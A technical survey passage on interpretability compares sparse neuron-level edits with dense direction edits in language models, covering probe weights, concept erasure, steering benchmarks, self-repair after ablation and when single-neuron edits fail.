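In a bigger layer, the gap between the participation ratio of the weights and the number of neurons that change with the concept can be much larger. Suppose the first neuron carries the concept plus 100 independent disturbances, and each of 100 other neurons carries just one of those disturbances. The best filter has a weight of 1 on the first neuron and −1 on each of the others. Its participation ratio is 101, although only one neuron changes with the concept.

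The filter can also be sparse when the pattern is dense. If 100 neurons all carry the concept but only one of them is free of noise, the best filter uses that neuron alone. The filter's participation ratio is 1 and the pattern's is 100. An edit along the filter would leave 99 of the 100 neurons unchanged. The sentiment neuron may be an example of this.

These examples are extreme, but Mehrafarin and Konstas measured low cosines between weights and pattern, which suggests that the two often differ greatly in current models. The density of the weights is therefore a poor estimate of the density of the pattern, and a researcher who wants to know which neurons a concept changes should compute both.

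### How much the weights depend on the data

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, trained 1,000 probes for each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", on the residual streams of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B. They trained each probe with an L2 penalty on a different random sample of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative descriptions. In the second-to-last layer, the weight vectors of two probes for the same concept typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 0.9.

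Weight vectors with a cosine of 0.85 can still contain a lot of noise. If each vector is a shared direction plus independent sampling noise, the cosine between two of them equals the fraction of squared length they have in common. At 0.85, about 15% of each vector's squared length would come from the particular sample.

This noise makes sparse directions look denser than they are. Suppose the shared direction were a single coordinate out of 4,096, the width of Llama 2 7B, and the noise were Gaussian. The participation ratio would rise only from 1 to 1.4, but 99% of the squared length would be spread over about 2,100 coordinates. Many small weights are therefore weak evidence of a dense concept unless they stay the same from one sample to the next. Averaging the weights over many samples removes most of the noise.

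All the samples for a concept came from one pool of 10,000 descriptions that GPT-4o generated, so the true variation is probably larger. Changing the negative examples can also change the direction itself. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe for politicians may learn to detect people in general if its negative examples are only random words, or anything political if they are only other people.

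A probe's weights also depend on its task. In Net2Vec, the weights for "dog" were closest to those for "cat" (cosine 0.81) when the task was to mark pixels, and to those for "muzzle" (cosine 0.73) when the task was to classify whole images. Both sets of weights came from the same layer of the same network. A muzzle helps to show that an image contains a dog, but it covers only a small part of the dog.

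Weights from separately trained networks can't be compared neuron by neuron because, as Konz and colleagues note, the networks may represent the same information along different axes.

### Readable but not used

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) raises two objections to ranking neurons with probes. One is that a probe's accuracy depends on both the quality of the ranking and the quality of the classifier. A probe may do well on its top 100 neurons because the ranking is good, or because almost any 100 neurons would be enough, as with the random units that beat the sentiment neuron. A fair test has to compare the chosen neurons with random sets of the same size.

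Their other objection is that a neuron can encode information that the model doesn't use. A single neuron identified French text in both the smallest and largest Pythia models, but the largest model hardly depended on it. Setting the neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, increased the loss on French text by 8% on average and had almost no effect on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the loss on French text increased by only 0.2%.

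Probe weights can also steer better than the theory of filters and patterns suggests. When Zhao and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B from angry film reviews towards joyful ones, adding the probe weights produced more joyful text than adding the difference of means for most of the steering strengths they tried. This was only one concept in one model, but it shows that a direction's usefulness for editing has to be measured.

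### What spiky and dense weights justify

If a few neurons have most of the weight and a probe restricted to them is nearly as accurate as the full one, those neurons are enough to read the concept on similar data. Other neurons may also represent the concept, and the top neurons may also represent other things. To test whether the concept can be read from the other neurons, one can remove the top neurons, train a new probe and see how far accuracy falls.

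When activations are on a common scale, a probe weight concentrated on one neuron is stronger evidence that no other neuron carries the concept equally well if the probe was trained with an L2 penalty rather than an L1 penalty. L2 divides the weight among neurons that carry the concept equally strongly and cleanly, while L1 can put it all on one of them even if there are hundreds.

Dense weights show only that this probe combines many neurons. The evidence that reading the concept requires many neurons is much stronger if accuracy also falls sharply when the probe is limited to a few, as it did for snakes in ResNet-18. Dense weights are also stronger evidence if the probe was trained with an L1 penalty, which would have dropped neurons that added nothing.

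Even then, some of the neurons may only be cancelling noise. We can conclude that the concept itself is dense only if the pattern, computed with other factors controlled, also has a participation ratio near the random baseline of a third of the layer.

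## What a sparse edit costs compared with a dense one

Changing only one neuron can shift the output of a probe with weight on 4,096 neurons, but that neuron has to change by a very large amount, which depends on the probe's weights.

### The shortest edit

Before the sigmoid, a linear probe computes w·h + b, so adding a vector δ to the activations h changes its output by w·δ. Suppose the output has to move by Δ. The dot product w·δ can't exceed |w||δ|, the product of the two lengths, and it reaches this maximum only when δ points along w. The shortest edit is therefore

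δ = Δ w / |w|², with length Δ / |w|

If only the neurons in a set S may change, the same argument applies to w_S, the weights on those neurons. The shortest edit is then Δ w_S / |w_S|², with length Δ / |w_S|.

The sparse edit is |w| / |w_S| times as long as the dense one. If S holds a share s of the probe's squared length, this ratio is 1/√s, and each neuron in S moves 1/s times as far as it would in the dense edit. For 4,096 weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, this gives:

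| Neurons edited | Share of squared length | Length of the edit (dense = 1) | Movement of each edited neuron (dense = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | 0.3% | 17 | 300 |
| Top 41 | 8% | 3.4 | 12 |
| Top 410 | 44% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| All 4,096 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the neurons by weight matters a lot, because an edit to 41 random neurons would have to be 10 times as long as the dense edit. If one neuron accounts for half of the direction's squared length, an edit to that neuron alone has to be only 1.4 times as long as the dense edit, even if the other half is spread over thousands of neurons.

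Suppose the activations are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe's output has to move by two of its own standard deviations. The dense edit moves a typical neuron by 0.03. An edit to the 41 neurons with the largest weights would have to move each by about 1, which is within their normal range, but an edit to the top neuron alone would have to move it by 35. Most of the reduction in edit size comes from going from one neuron to a few dozen.

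### Other ways to measure the cost

Length is only one possible cost, and other costs favor different edits:

| Cost | Cheapest edit |
|---|---|
| Number of neurons changed | any one neuron with nonzero weight |
| Sum of absolute changes | the neuron with the largest weight |
| Length | all neurons, along w |
| Distance from normal activations | all neurons, along Σw |

With the Gaussian weights above, the one-neuron edit is 17 times as long as the dense edit, but its sum of absolute changes is a third as large. Length is calculated from the squares of the changes, so one big change adds much more to it than many small ones with the same total.

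The first three costs ignore which activations the network normally produces. The last one takes this into account by measuring an edit as √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This expresses the edit in standard deviations and allows for correlations between neurons. The cheapest edit that moves the probe's output by Δ is now

δ = Δ Σw / (wᵀΣw)

so it follows the pattern Σw and not the probe's weights. Suppose two neurons each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and the probe reads only the first. Raising the first neuron by 1 is the shortest edit and the sparsest, but it produces a combination about seven standard deviations from normal, because the two neurons almost never differ by that much. Raising the second by 0.99 as well reduces the distance to 1.

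Sparse probe weights can call for a dense edit, and the reverse also happens. For example, a probe with weights (1, −1) may use its second neuron only to cancel noise. The shortest edit then changes both neurons, but the edit that keeps activations closest to normal changes only the first.

### Erasing a concept

Changing one probe's output still leaves the concept detectable by other probes. A concept is linearly erased when no linear probe can predict it better than by always giving the same answer. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that this requires zero covariance between the activations and the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this means that the average activation is the same with and without the concept.

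If the two groups have different average activations, a linear probe along the difference has some information about the concept. If the averages are the same, no linear probe can beat a constant prediction, because the losses used to train linear probes, such as the logistic loss, are convex. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average activation. The probe gives the same output at that activation for both groups, so it does no better than predicting that output every time.

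The guarantee covers only losses of this kind. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a linear score can still rank examples with the concept above those without it more often than chance, even when the two groups have equal averages. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 0 without the concept, while with the concept it is 1 in 90% of examples and −9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, but an example with the concept has the higher activation 90% of the time.

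LEACE is the edit of the form "matrix times activations plus a constant" that meets the condition with the smallest expected squared change. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula simplifies to

h becomes h − d · (w·(h − μ)) / (w·d), with w = Σ⁻¹d

where d is the difference between the two averages and μ is the overall average. LEACE thus reads the concept along w, which corrects for noise, and subtracts along d. Since Σw = d, this is also the direction that moves w's output while staying closest to normal activations. Belrose and colleagues prove that the result is closest to the original activations under every inner product at once, so the choice between length and distance from normal activations no longer matters.

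A sparse edit can't meet this condition if d is dense, because every neuron whose average differs between the groups has to change. Suppose again that 4,096 activations are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and that d has Gaussian entries and a length of 4. If half the examples have the concept, the best linear classifier is right 97.7% of the time. After an edit equalizes the averages of the 41 neurons that differ most, a newly trained classifier is still right 97.2% of the time. Equalizing 410 neurons lowers its accuracy to 93.3%, and even with half the layer equalized, it is still right 70% of the time.

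Changing 41 neurons was enough to move a given probe, with an edit 3.4 times the minimum length, but equalizing 41 neurons barely makes the concept harder to read. Equalizing them could still change the model's behavior if later layers read the concept mainly from those neurons.

### Changing one attribute of a city

These derivations predict that dense edits are better than sparse ones at changing one thing without affecting the rest. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset for comparing how well methods do this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A method has to find the part of Llama 2 7B's activations that encodes, for example, a city's continent.

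To test the edit, Huang and colleagues run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace only that part of the activations with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". They make the same replacement for "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The final score is the average of how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often other attributes stay the same.

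The most direct comparison is between two methods trained to make the model give the new answer. One learns a mask, which selects coordinates of the residual stream and copies their values from the other run. The other, distributed alignment search, learns k directions at right angles and copies the activations along them:

h becomes h − WᵀWh + WᵀWh′

Here the rows of W are the directions and h′ comes from the other run. Huang and colleagues also trained a version of each method with a second objective of leaving the other attributes unchanged.

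| Edit | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from an adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask on coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Mask, second objective added | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Learned directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Learned directions, second objective added | 60.1 | 65.6 |

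Learned directions beat masks with either objective. An edit that did nothing would score close to 50 because it would leave all the other attributes intact, so the mask and the SAE features barely improved on doing nothing, if at all. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because a classifier chose its features by how well they predicted the attribute, whereas the masks and learned directions were trained on the model's answers.

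Changing more dimensions generally changed the target attribute more often but also disturbed other attributes more. The best method scored well using about 4% of the dimensions, or roughly 160 directions, each of which can involve all 4,096 coordinates. Without the second objective, editing the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. No method trained with labels could fully separate a city's country from its language, so some side effects may come from how the model stores the attributes.

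Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and more tasks in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They also trained the masks on SAE features and principal components, which removes the disadvantage the SAE had in *RAVEL*. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer after an edit at the best layer.

| What the edit should change | Learned directions | Mask on coordinates | Mask on SAE features | Whole vector |
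|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, questions about colors | 91% | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| Position of the right answer, school science questions | 84% | 82% | 67% | 72% |
| A city's continent | 83% | 80% | 72% | 62% |
| A city's country | 64% | 59% | 57% | 53% |
| A city's language | 70% | 64% | 57% | 57% |
| Whether an addition carries a one | 65% | 58% | 55% | 45% |

Learned directions did best in every row, but they beat the mask by only 2 to 7 percentage points except on the color questions. SAE features did worse than plain coordinates in every row. Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions not aligned with the axes are generally better units, although single coordinates are a strong baseline.

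Both benchmarks edit the residual stream, whose axes are mostly arbitrary, so a mask on MLP neurons might do better. The learned directions are also much less constrained than a mask. Any k coordinates are one possible set of k orthogonal directions, so with the same k, learned directions should never do worse on the training data. A mask can also select hundreds of coordinates, so these results compare choices of axes more than small edits with large ones.

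### Steering text towards a concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each model. Most methods found one direction per concept from 144 training examples and added it to the residual stream. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating reduces it sharply. For each method and concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half the instructions and scored that strength on the other half.

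| Method | Detecting the concept (1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. This fits the idea that an edit should follow the way activations normally vary with the concept, not the shortest path to a different probe output. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite when steering film reviews, but only for one concept. In the SAE results, too, a feature that detected the concept better didn't steer better.

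All these directions are dense in the residual stream, so *AxBench* doesn't test edits to only a few of the model's own units, but it does show that density is far from enough to steer a model well. ReFT-r1, whose training includes the text that the steered model should write, scored more than twice as high as the difference of means but still did much worse than asking for the concept in a prompt.

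In *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared editing MLP neurons with three other ways to make Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B express six emotions. To edit neurons, they treated the emotion's name as the correct next word, selected the neurons with the highest attribution scores for that word and multiplied their activations by a constant. The other edits set one SAE feature to a high value, added a difference of means, or fine-tuned all the output weights of one MLP layer. GPT-4 rated the emotion in the text before and after each edit. The table shows how often each edit succeeded.

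| Model and layer | Neurons | SAE feature | Difference of means | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 38% | – | 100% | 39% |
| Llama, layer 20 | 34% | 98% | 83% | 26% |
| Llama, layer 30 | 47% | 73% | 62% | 36% |
| Gemma, layer 5 | 46% | – | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma, layer 15 | 45% | – | 99% | 26% |
| Gemma, layer 24 | 48% | 96% | 47% | 27% |

A dash means that features were found for few or none of the emotions in that layer. Dense edits of the residual stream usually did much better than edits of neurons, with one exception in Gemma's layer 24, where scaling neurons was about as good as adding the difference of means. Fine-tuning usually did worst, even though it changed a whole weight matrix.

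Han, Wu and colleagues then examined which words became more likely when they edited for anger. In their example, scaling neurons made "anger" about 7 times as likely but synonyms such as "rage" and "fury" only 1.8 times as likely. The SAE feature made "anger" about 1,100 times as likely and its synonyms 220 times as likely. The researchers conclude that the neurons capture a word pattern, not the concept. But they chose the neurons for their effect on the probability of "anger" alone. Neurons chosen for their effect on a range of angry text might behave differently.

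Han, Wu and colleagues also calculated which neurons would have to change to produce the two residual-stream edits. In Llama's layer 30, about 66% of these neurons were the same for the SAE feature and the difference of means, but only 0.4% of them were among the neurons chosen by attribution. They ranked neurons by relative change, which favors neurons that were almost inactive before the edit. Even so, the poor results for neurons may be partly due to which neurons they edited, as well as how few.

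### Steering only some coordinates

A dense edit also moves coordinates that have nothing to do with the concept, or that already have the desired value. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, start from a dense steering vector v, the difference of means between desired and undesired text, and decide separately for each residual coordinate whether to apply it:

1. The separability gate keeps a coordinate only if its activations reliably differ between desired and undesired examples. With 700 examples of each kind, a randomly chosen undesired example must have the higher activation in more than 61% or fewer than 39% of pairs.
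2. The posterior gate checks the coordinate each time the model generates a token. It applies the edit only if the current activation is more likely under the undesired examples than under the desired ones, assuming a bell curve for each.

An existing method called DSAS scales the whole vector according to how strongly a probe detects the undesired behavior. Fereidouni and colleagues added their gates to it and searched for the lowest toxicity they could reach without harming the model much, allowing perplexity to rise by at most 5% and the average probability of the right answer on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to fall by at most 3%.

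| Edit | Toxic continuations, Gemma 3 4B | Toxic continuations, Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| DSAS, all coordinates | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| With the separability gate | 2.06% | 3.18% |
| With the posterior gate | 1.26% | 1.86% |
| With both gates | 0.48% | 2.32% |

When Fereidouni and colleagues removed concepts such as "football" and "church" from generated text, DSAS alone again did worse than both gates together. The separability gate alone made Gemma's results worse, raising the remaining score from 68% to 71% of its original value.

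These results are evidence against applying a dense vector everywhere, but they don't show that a few coordinates are enough, because many coordinates may pass both gates. Most of the benefit comes from the posterior gate, which selects different coordinates for different tokens, something no fixed sparse edit can do. The advantage may therefore come less from sparsity than from no longer changing a coordinate once it is where it should be. Repeating the experiment after a random rotation of the coordinates would show whether the advantage depends on the model's own axes.

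### Dense edits through unused pathways

Learned dense directions can also work for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an edit along a direction can activate a normally dormant pathway that makes the model behave as if a concept had changed.

Consider a network that receives an input x, which is 1 or −1, and has three neurons n_1, n_2 and n_3 with the values (x, x, 0). The output is n_1 + 2n_3, which equals x. The second neuron doesn't affect the output, and the third would affect it but is always 0. If, in a run with x = 1, we replace the component along the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 with its value from a run with x = −1, we add (0, −1, −1) to the activations. They become (1, 0, −1), and the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1.

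The output has flipped exactly as if x had changed, but the first neuron, which normally determines the output, is still at 1. The edit turned a difference in the second neuron, which has no effect, into a change in the third, which normally never changes. A neuron mask would not have caused this misleading flip, because copying the second and third neurons from the other run gives (1, −1, 0), which leaves the output at 1.

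They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "Lisa and Max went to the park and Max gave a flower to". They trained a direction in an MLP layer that earlier research had not included in the circuit for this task. Editing along the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 1.3 logits, while replacing the layer's entire activation vector increased it by 0.4.

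MLP layers can contain many such directions. A layer with 4d neurons writes to only d residual coordinates, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden layer have no effect on its output. Any of these dimensions that correlates with a concept could be combined with a dormant dimension that does affect the output. Measuring an edit's distance from normal activations in standard deviations, rather than its length, would expose the problem, because any change to a neuron that never varies is infinitely many standard deviations from normal.

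Makelov and colleagues want further evidence that the model itself uses the edited direction, though they don't reject edits along directions in general. *RAVEL* and *MIB* mostly edit the residual stream, where no single output matrix discards three quarters of the dimensions. Dormant directions may still exist there, so a high score for learned directions is better evidence of how to change the model's answer than of how the model stores a concept.

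### Where the linear argument stops

The formulas for the shortest edit assume that the output is linear in the activations, which is true of a probe but not of a model's behavior. They still hold for a very small edit if we replace w with the slope of the model's output with respect to each neuron. These slopes change as the edit grows. A sparse edit has to move each neuron it changes much further than a dense edit does, so it is likely to be the first to leave the range where the original slopes apply.

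In *AxBench*, stronger steering made responses follow the instruction less well for every method. It generally made the concept more prominent in the later layers, but in the earlier layers the concept score rose and then fell, whereas a linear model of steering would predict a steady rise.

Normalization is one source of nonlinearity. Transformers usually rescale the residual vector to a standard size before passing it to each layer. With 4,096 coordinates of typical size 1, the vector has length 64. Moving one coordinate by 35, as in the earlier example, increases the length to about 73, so normalization shrinks all the other coordinates by 12%. The equivalent dense edit has length 2 and shrinks them very little.

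Linear erasure has a similar limit. Suppose a neuron's activation h is always 0 when a concept is absent, and is 1 or −1 equally often when it is present. The average of h is 0 in both cases, so no linear probe does better than a constant prediction. But two ReLU neurons can compute ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h), the absolute value of h, which is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The next MLP layer could therefore still use a concept that LEACE has erased.

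Some variables may not lie along fixed directions. No method in *MIB* did better than chance on the carried one in addition for Gemma 2 2B, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may represent this variable nonlinearly or not at all. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark from methods that used nonlinear functions during training.

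Nonlinearity can also help sparse edits. When Ernst and colleagues optimized edits directly for the model's answers, changing 64 attention-head outputs worked almost as well as changing thousands. The formulas give the size of the edit needed to move a probe's output by a fixed amount, but a small change in a few well-chosen places may be enough to change the model's answer.

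## Why changing one neuron often fails, and when it works

Setting a neuron to zero often changes a model's behavior very little, even when the neuron clearly responds to the concept being edited. One possible reason is that the concept is dense. Other reasons call for different remedies, so it helps to know which one applies before editing.

### Other neurons carry the same information

Suppose two neurons both detect French text, and a later layer uses whichever activation is larger. Zeroing either neuron alone changes nothing, so anyone who tests neurons one at a time will conclude that neither matters. But zeroing both removes the signal.

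Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class matter more than the rest. They scored each neuron by

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favorite class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that is active for only one class scores 1, and a neuron that is equally active for all classes scores 0. They then set one neuron at a time to zero and measured the loss on test images.

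Selectivity did not reliably predict the damage. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons hardly mattered. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers.

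Redundancy would explain these results, but they could also arise if the selective neurons had little effect on the network's output. Some evidence for redundancy comes from networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off a fraction of the neurons at each training step. These networks lost almost no training accuracy until Morcos and colleagues had removed about that fraction of their neurons. Beyond that point, networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on real labels. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that a memorizing network would make just enough copies of its information to withstand dropout.

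Total loss can also hide damage to individual classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found that some units matter a lot for particular classes, and that this specialization is stronger for units than for random directions, though the two differed little for overall accuracy. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), gains in other classes can offset the damage, and the damaged class isn't always the one the unit responds to.

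*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating class-selective neurons does more damage early in training than later. Other neurons may learn the same information as training continues, but this result alone doesn't establish that.

### Later layers compensate

Even if no other neuron has the same information, later layers may react to an ablation in ways that partly cancel it. To measure this, researchers compare two quantities. A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to a token's logit. For a neuron with activation n_i and output weights w_i, this is n_i (w_i·u), where u is the model's output vector for that token and the final normalization stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when all later layers run on the altered activations. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language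 Models*, define

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in direct effect)

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured compensation for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output with its output for a different prompt, then added up how much the direct effects of all later layers changed. When they did this to attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer whose contribution grew, and the rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token and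 now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the cause.

Later layers also partly compensate when a single attention head is removed on ordinary text, but less consistently. Rushing and Nanda found this repair in several model families, and its size varied widely from one token to the next. On some tokens the repair was larger than the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

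Some of this happens without any later component reacting. The final normalization divides the residual vector by its size, S. If an ablation shrinks the vector, the model divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablated component had a direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the vector's size hides more than half of the component's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

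Individual neurons can also compensate for an ablated head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

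Do such neurons switch on in response to damage, or were they working against the signal all along? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, answer this for one task, in which four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in the claim it makes, so that one is true and the other false. In each model, they identified one or two MLP neurons that strongly support the correct verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation (λ = 1) through the midpoint between the two statements (λ = 0) to the partner's activation (λ = −1). The contribution of a later unit r to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

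E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

For example, a unit with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the normal model, so it works against the correct verdict. It contributes 1 at the midpoint and 3 after a full swap. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat at first and then rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between quite well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). On this task, most of what looks like repair is existing opposition that weakens along with the signal. But Ahmad and colleagues tested only one-word verdicts, and mostly picked units whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth.

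This kind of opposition can run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one by one, from Pythia-410M. As these heads were removed, the heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less and less, until almost no suppression remained.

Ablating one component at a time makes backups easy to miss. GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads for a task in which it completes a sentence with the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by their importance in the intact model, which separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

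### The neuron serves several concepts

An edit can remove its target and still fail because of what else it changes. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that even the units most strongly associated with one concept consistently respond to others. In a 2025 preprint of the same work, Haider and colleagues selected the 30% of units in a layer of GPT-2 that were most active for positive film reviews and the 30% most active for negative ones. More than 60% of the units were in both sets, twice as many as chance would produce. (These units are coordinates of the hidden state, not MLP neurons, so they may be more mixed to begin with.)

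Zeroing the 30% of units most active for one of six emotions lowered accuracy on that emotion by 59 to 88 percentage points. It also lowered average accuracy on the other five by 1 to 30 points.

Haider and colleagues' alternative, NeuronLens, zeroes a unit only while its activation is in the range typical of the target concept. A unit's activations for each concept roughly follow a bell curve, and the range extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which covers about 98.8% of them. Suppose a unit averages 3 for sports news and 1 for business news, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. The range for sports is 2 to 4, and only 0.6% of business articles fall inside it. But if business news averaged 2.5, 89% of business articles would, and the edit would damage both concepts almost equally. Haider and colleagues found some units where the concepts' ranges barely overlap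 and others where they overlap heavily.

Limiting the edit to a range reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points compared with zeroing the same units everywhere, with a similar effect on the target. These experiments still edited 30% to 50% of the units at once, so they do not show that editing one unit is enough.

### The output breaks before the behavior changes

Editing a dense direction through one neuron often requires activations that the neuron never has in normal use. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) distinguish two harms from such edits: the model loses whatever the neuron was computing, and later layers receive unfamiliar inputs.

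Their results for Mistral 7B suggest that unfamiliar inputs can cause most of the loss in accuracy. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50% when half of its attention-head outputs were fixed at their averages, and to between 18% and 27% when half were replaced by values from randomly generated inputs. Both edits remove the same share of the outputs, so the replacement values must account for the difference. The least damaging replacement varies by network. Morcos and colleagues found zeros less damaging than averages in their CIFAR-10 networks, whereas averages did slightly better in Mistral.

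Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, proposes a way to tell when one can push a single neuron far enough to change a behavior without wrecking the text. Adding t times the neuron's output weights v to the residual vector r gives r + tv. The next normalization discards the length of this vector, so the edit matters only through the angle θ between the new vector and v. The original r is usually almost at a right angle to v, which gives

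g = t|v| / |r|

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

The ratio g is the length of the edit relative to the residual vector. The cosine rises from 0 with no edit to 0.71 when the edit is as long as the residual vector. As the edit grows further, the cosine approaches 1, and the neuron's direction outweighs everything else the model has computed for that token.

This scale has two thresholds: the trigger, where the behavior changes, and the ceiling, where the output becomes repetitive or nonsensical. One neuron can control the behavior only if the trigger is lower than the ceiling.

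Liu gave Llama 3.1 8B simple sums while gradually increasing an edit to one layer 19 neuron. The model kept adding until the cosine reached about 0.3, then switched to multiplying the two numbers. Its answers began to break down around 0.75, close to a ceiling of about 0.84. The edit has to be about a third as long as the residual vector to switch the operation, and about one and a half times as long to destroy the output. One neuron's contribution therefore has to be very large to switch the operation, but a wide range of strengths works.

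Randomly chosen neurons in Llama and Qwen models had average ceilings of 0.81 to 0.86, but in Gemma 3 4B the ceiling was only about 0.3. A behavior with the operator's trigger would be almost impossible to control in Gemma. Gemma also normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a single neuron can't push the cosine above 0.19, however strongly it activates.

Liu concedes that the rule is close to a definition, because controlling a behavior means changing it before the output collapses. Its value depends on predicting the two thresholds in advance. For 15 neurons not used to develop the account, Liu predicted the ceiling with an average error of 0.14. Liu also correctly predicted whether an edit would work for 11 of the 15, one more than always predicting success would have gotten right. Liu cannot calculate the trigger from the weights, so it has to be estimated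 from measurements of similar behaviors.

### Nothing downstream uses the neuron

A neuron can follow a concept perfectly without influencing the model's answer if later layers don't read the direction of its output weights.

A neuron doesn't necessarily influence the model's answer just because its output weights seem to express the concept. Ahmad and colleagues first listed every neuron whose output weights strongly promote or suppress words such as "truth", "false" or "wrong". Only one or two of these neurons per model were main supports of the verdict. Some of the others made no difference in the normal model, and some worked against the correct answer.

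The weights of later layers are more informative. For each later unit, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely its input weights aligned with the main neuron's output weights. This alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the strength of the unit's response. The alignment doesn't show whether the unit strengthens or weakens the signal, and it leaves out indirect routes through other layers.

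Ablation alone often can't distinguish an unused neuron from a redundant one. Zeroing the French neuron in the largest Pythia model did almost no harm, either because the model didn't use that neuron or because other neurons supplied the same information.

Editing a neuron can also fail because the neuron is too close to the model's output. Liu found two neurons in the last tenth of the layers of Qwen models where editing never changed the intended behavior at any strength that kept the text coherent. Too few layers remained after the edit to turn it into a different answer.

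### When one neuron is enough

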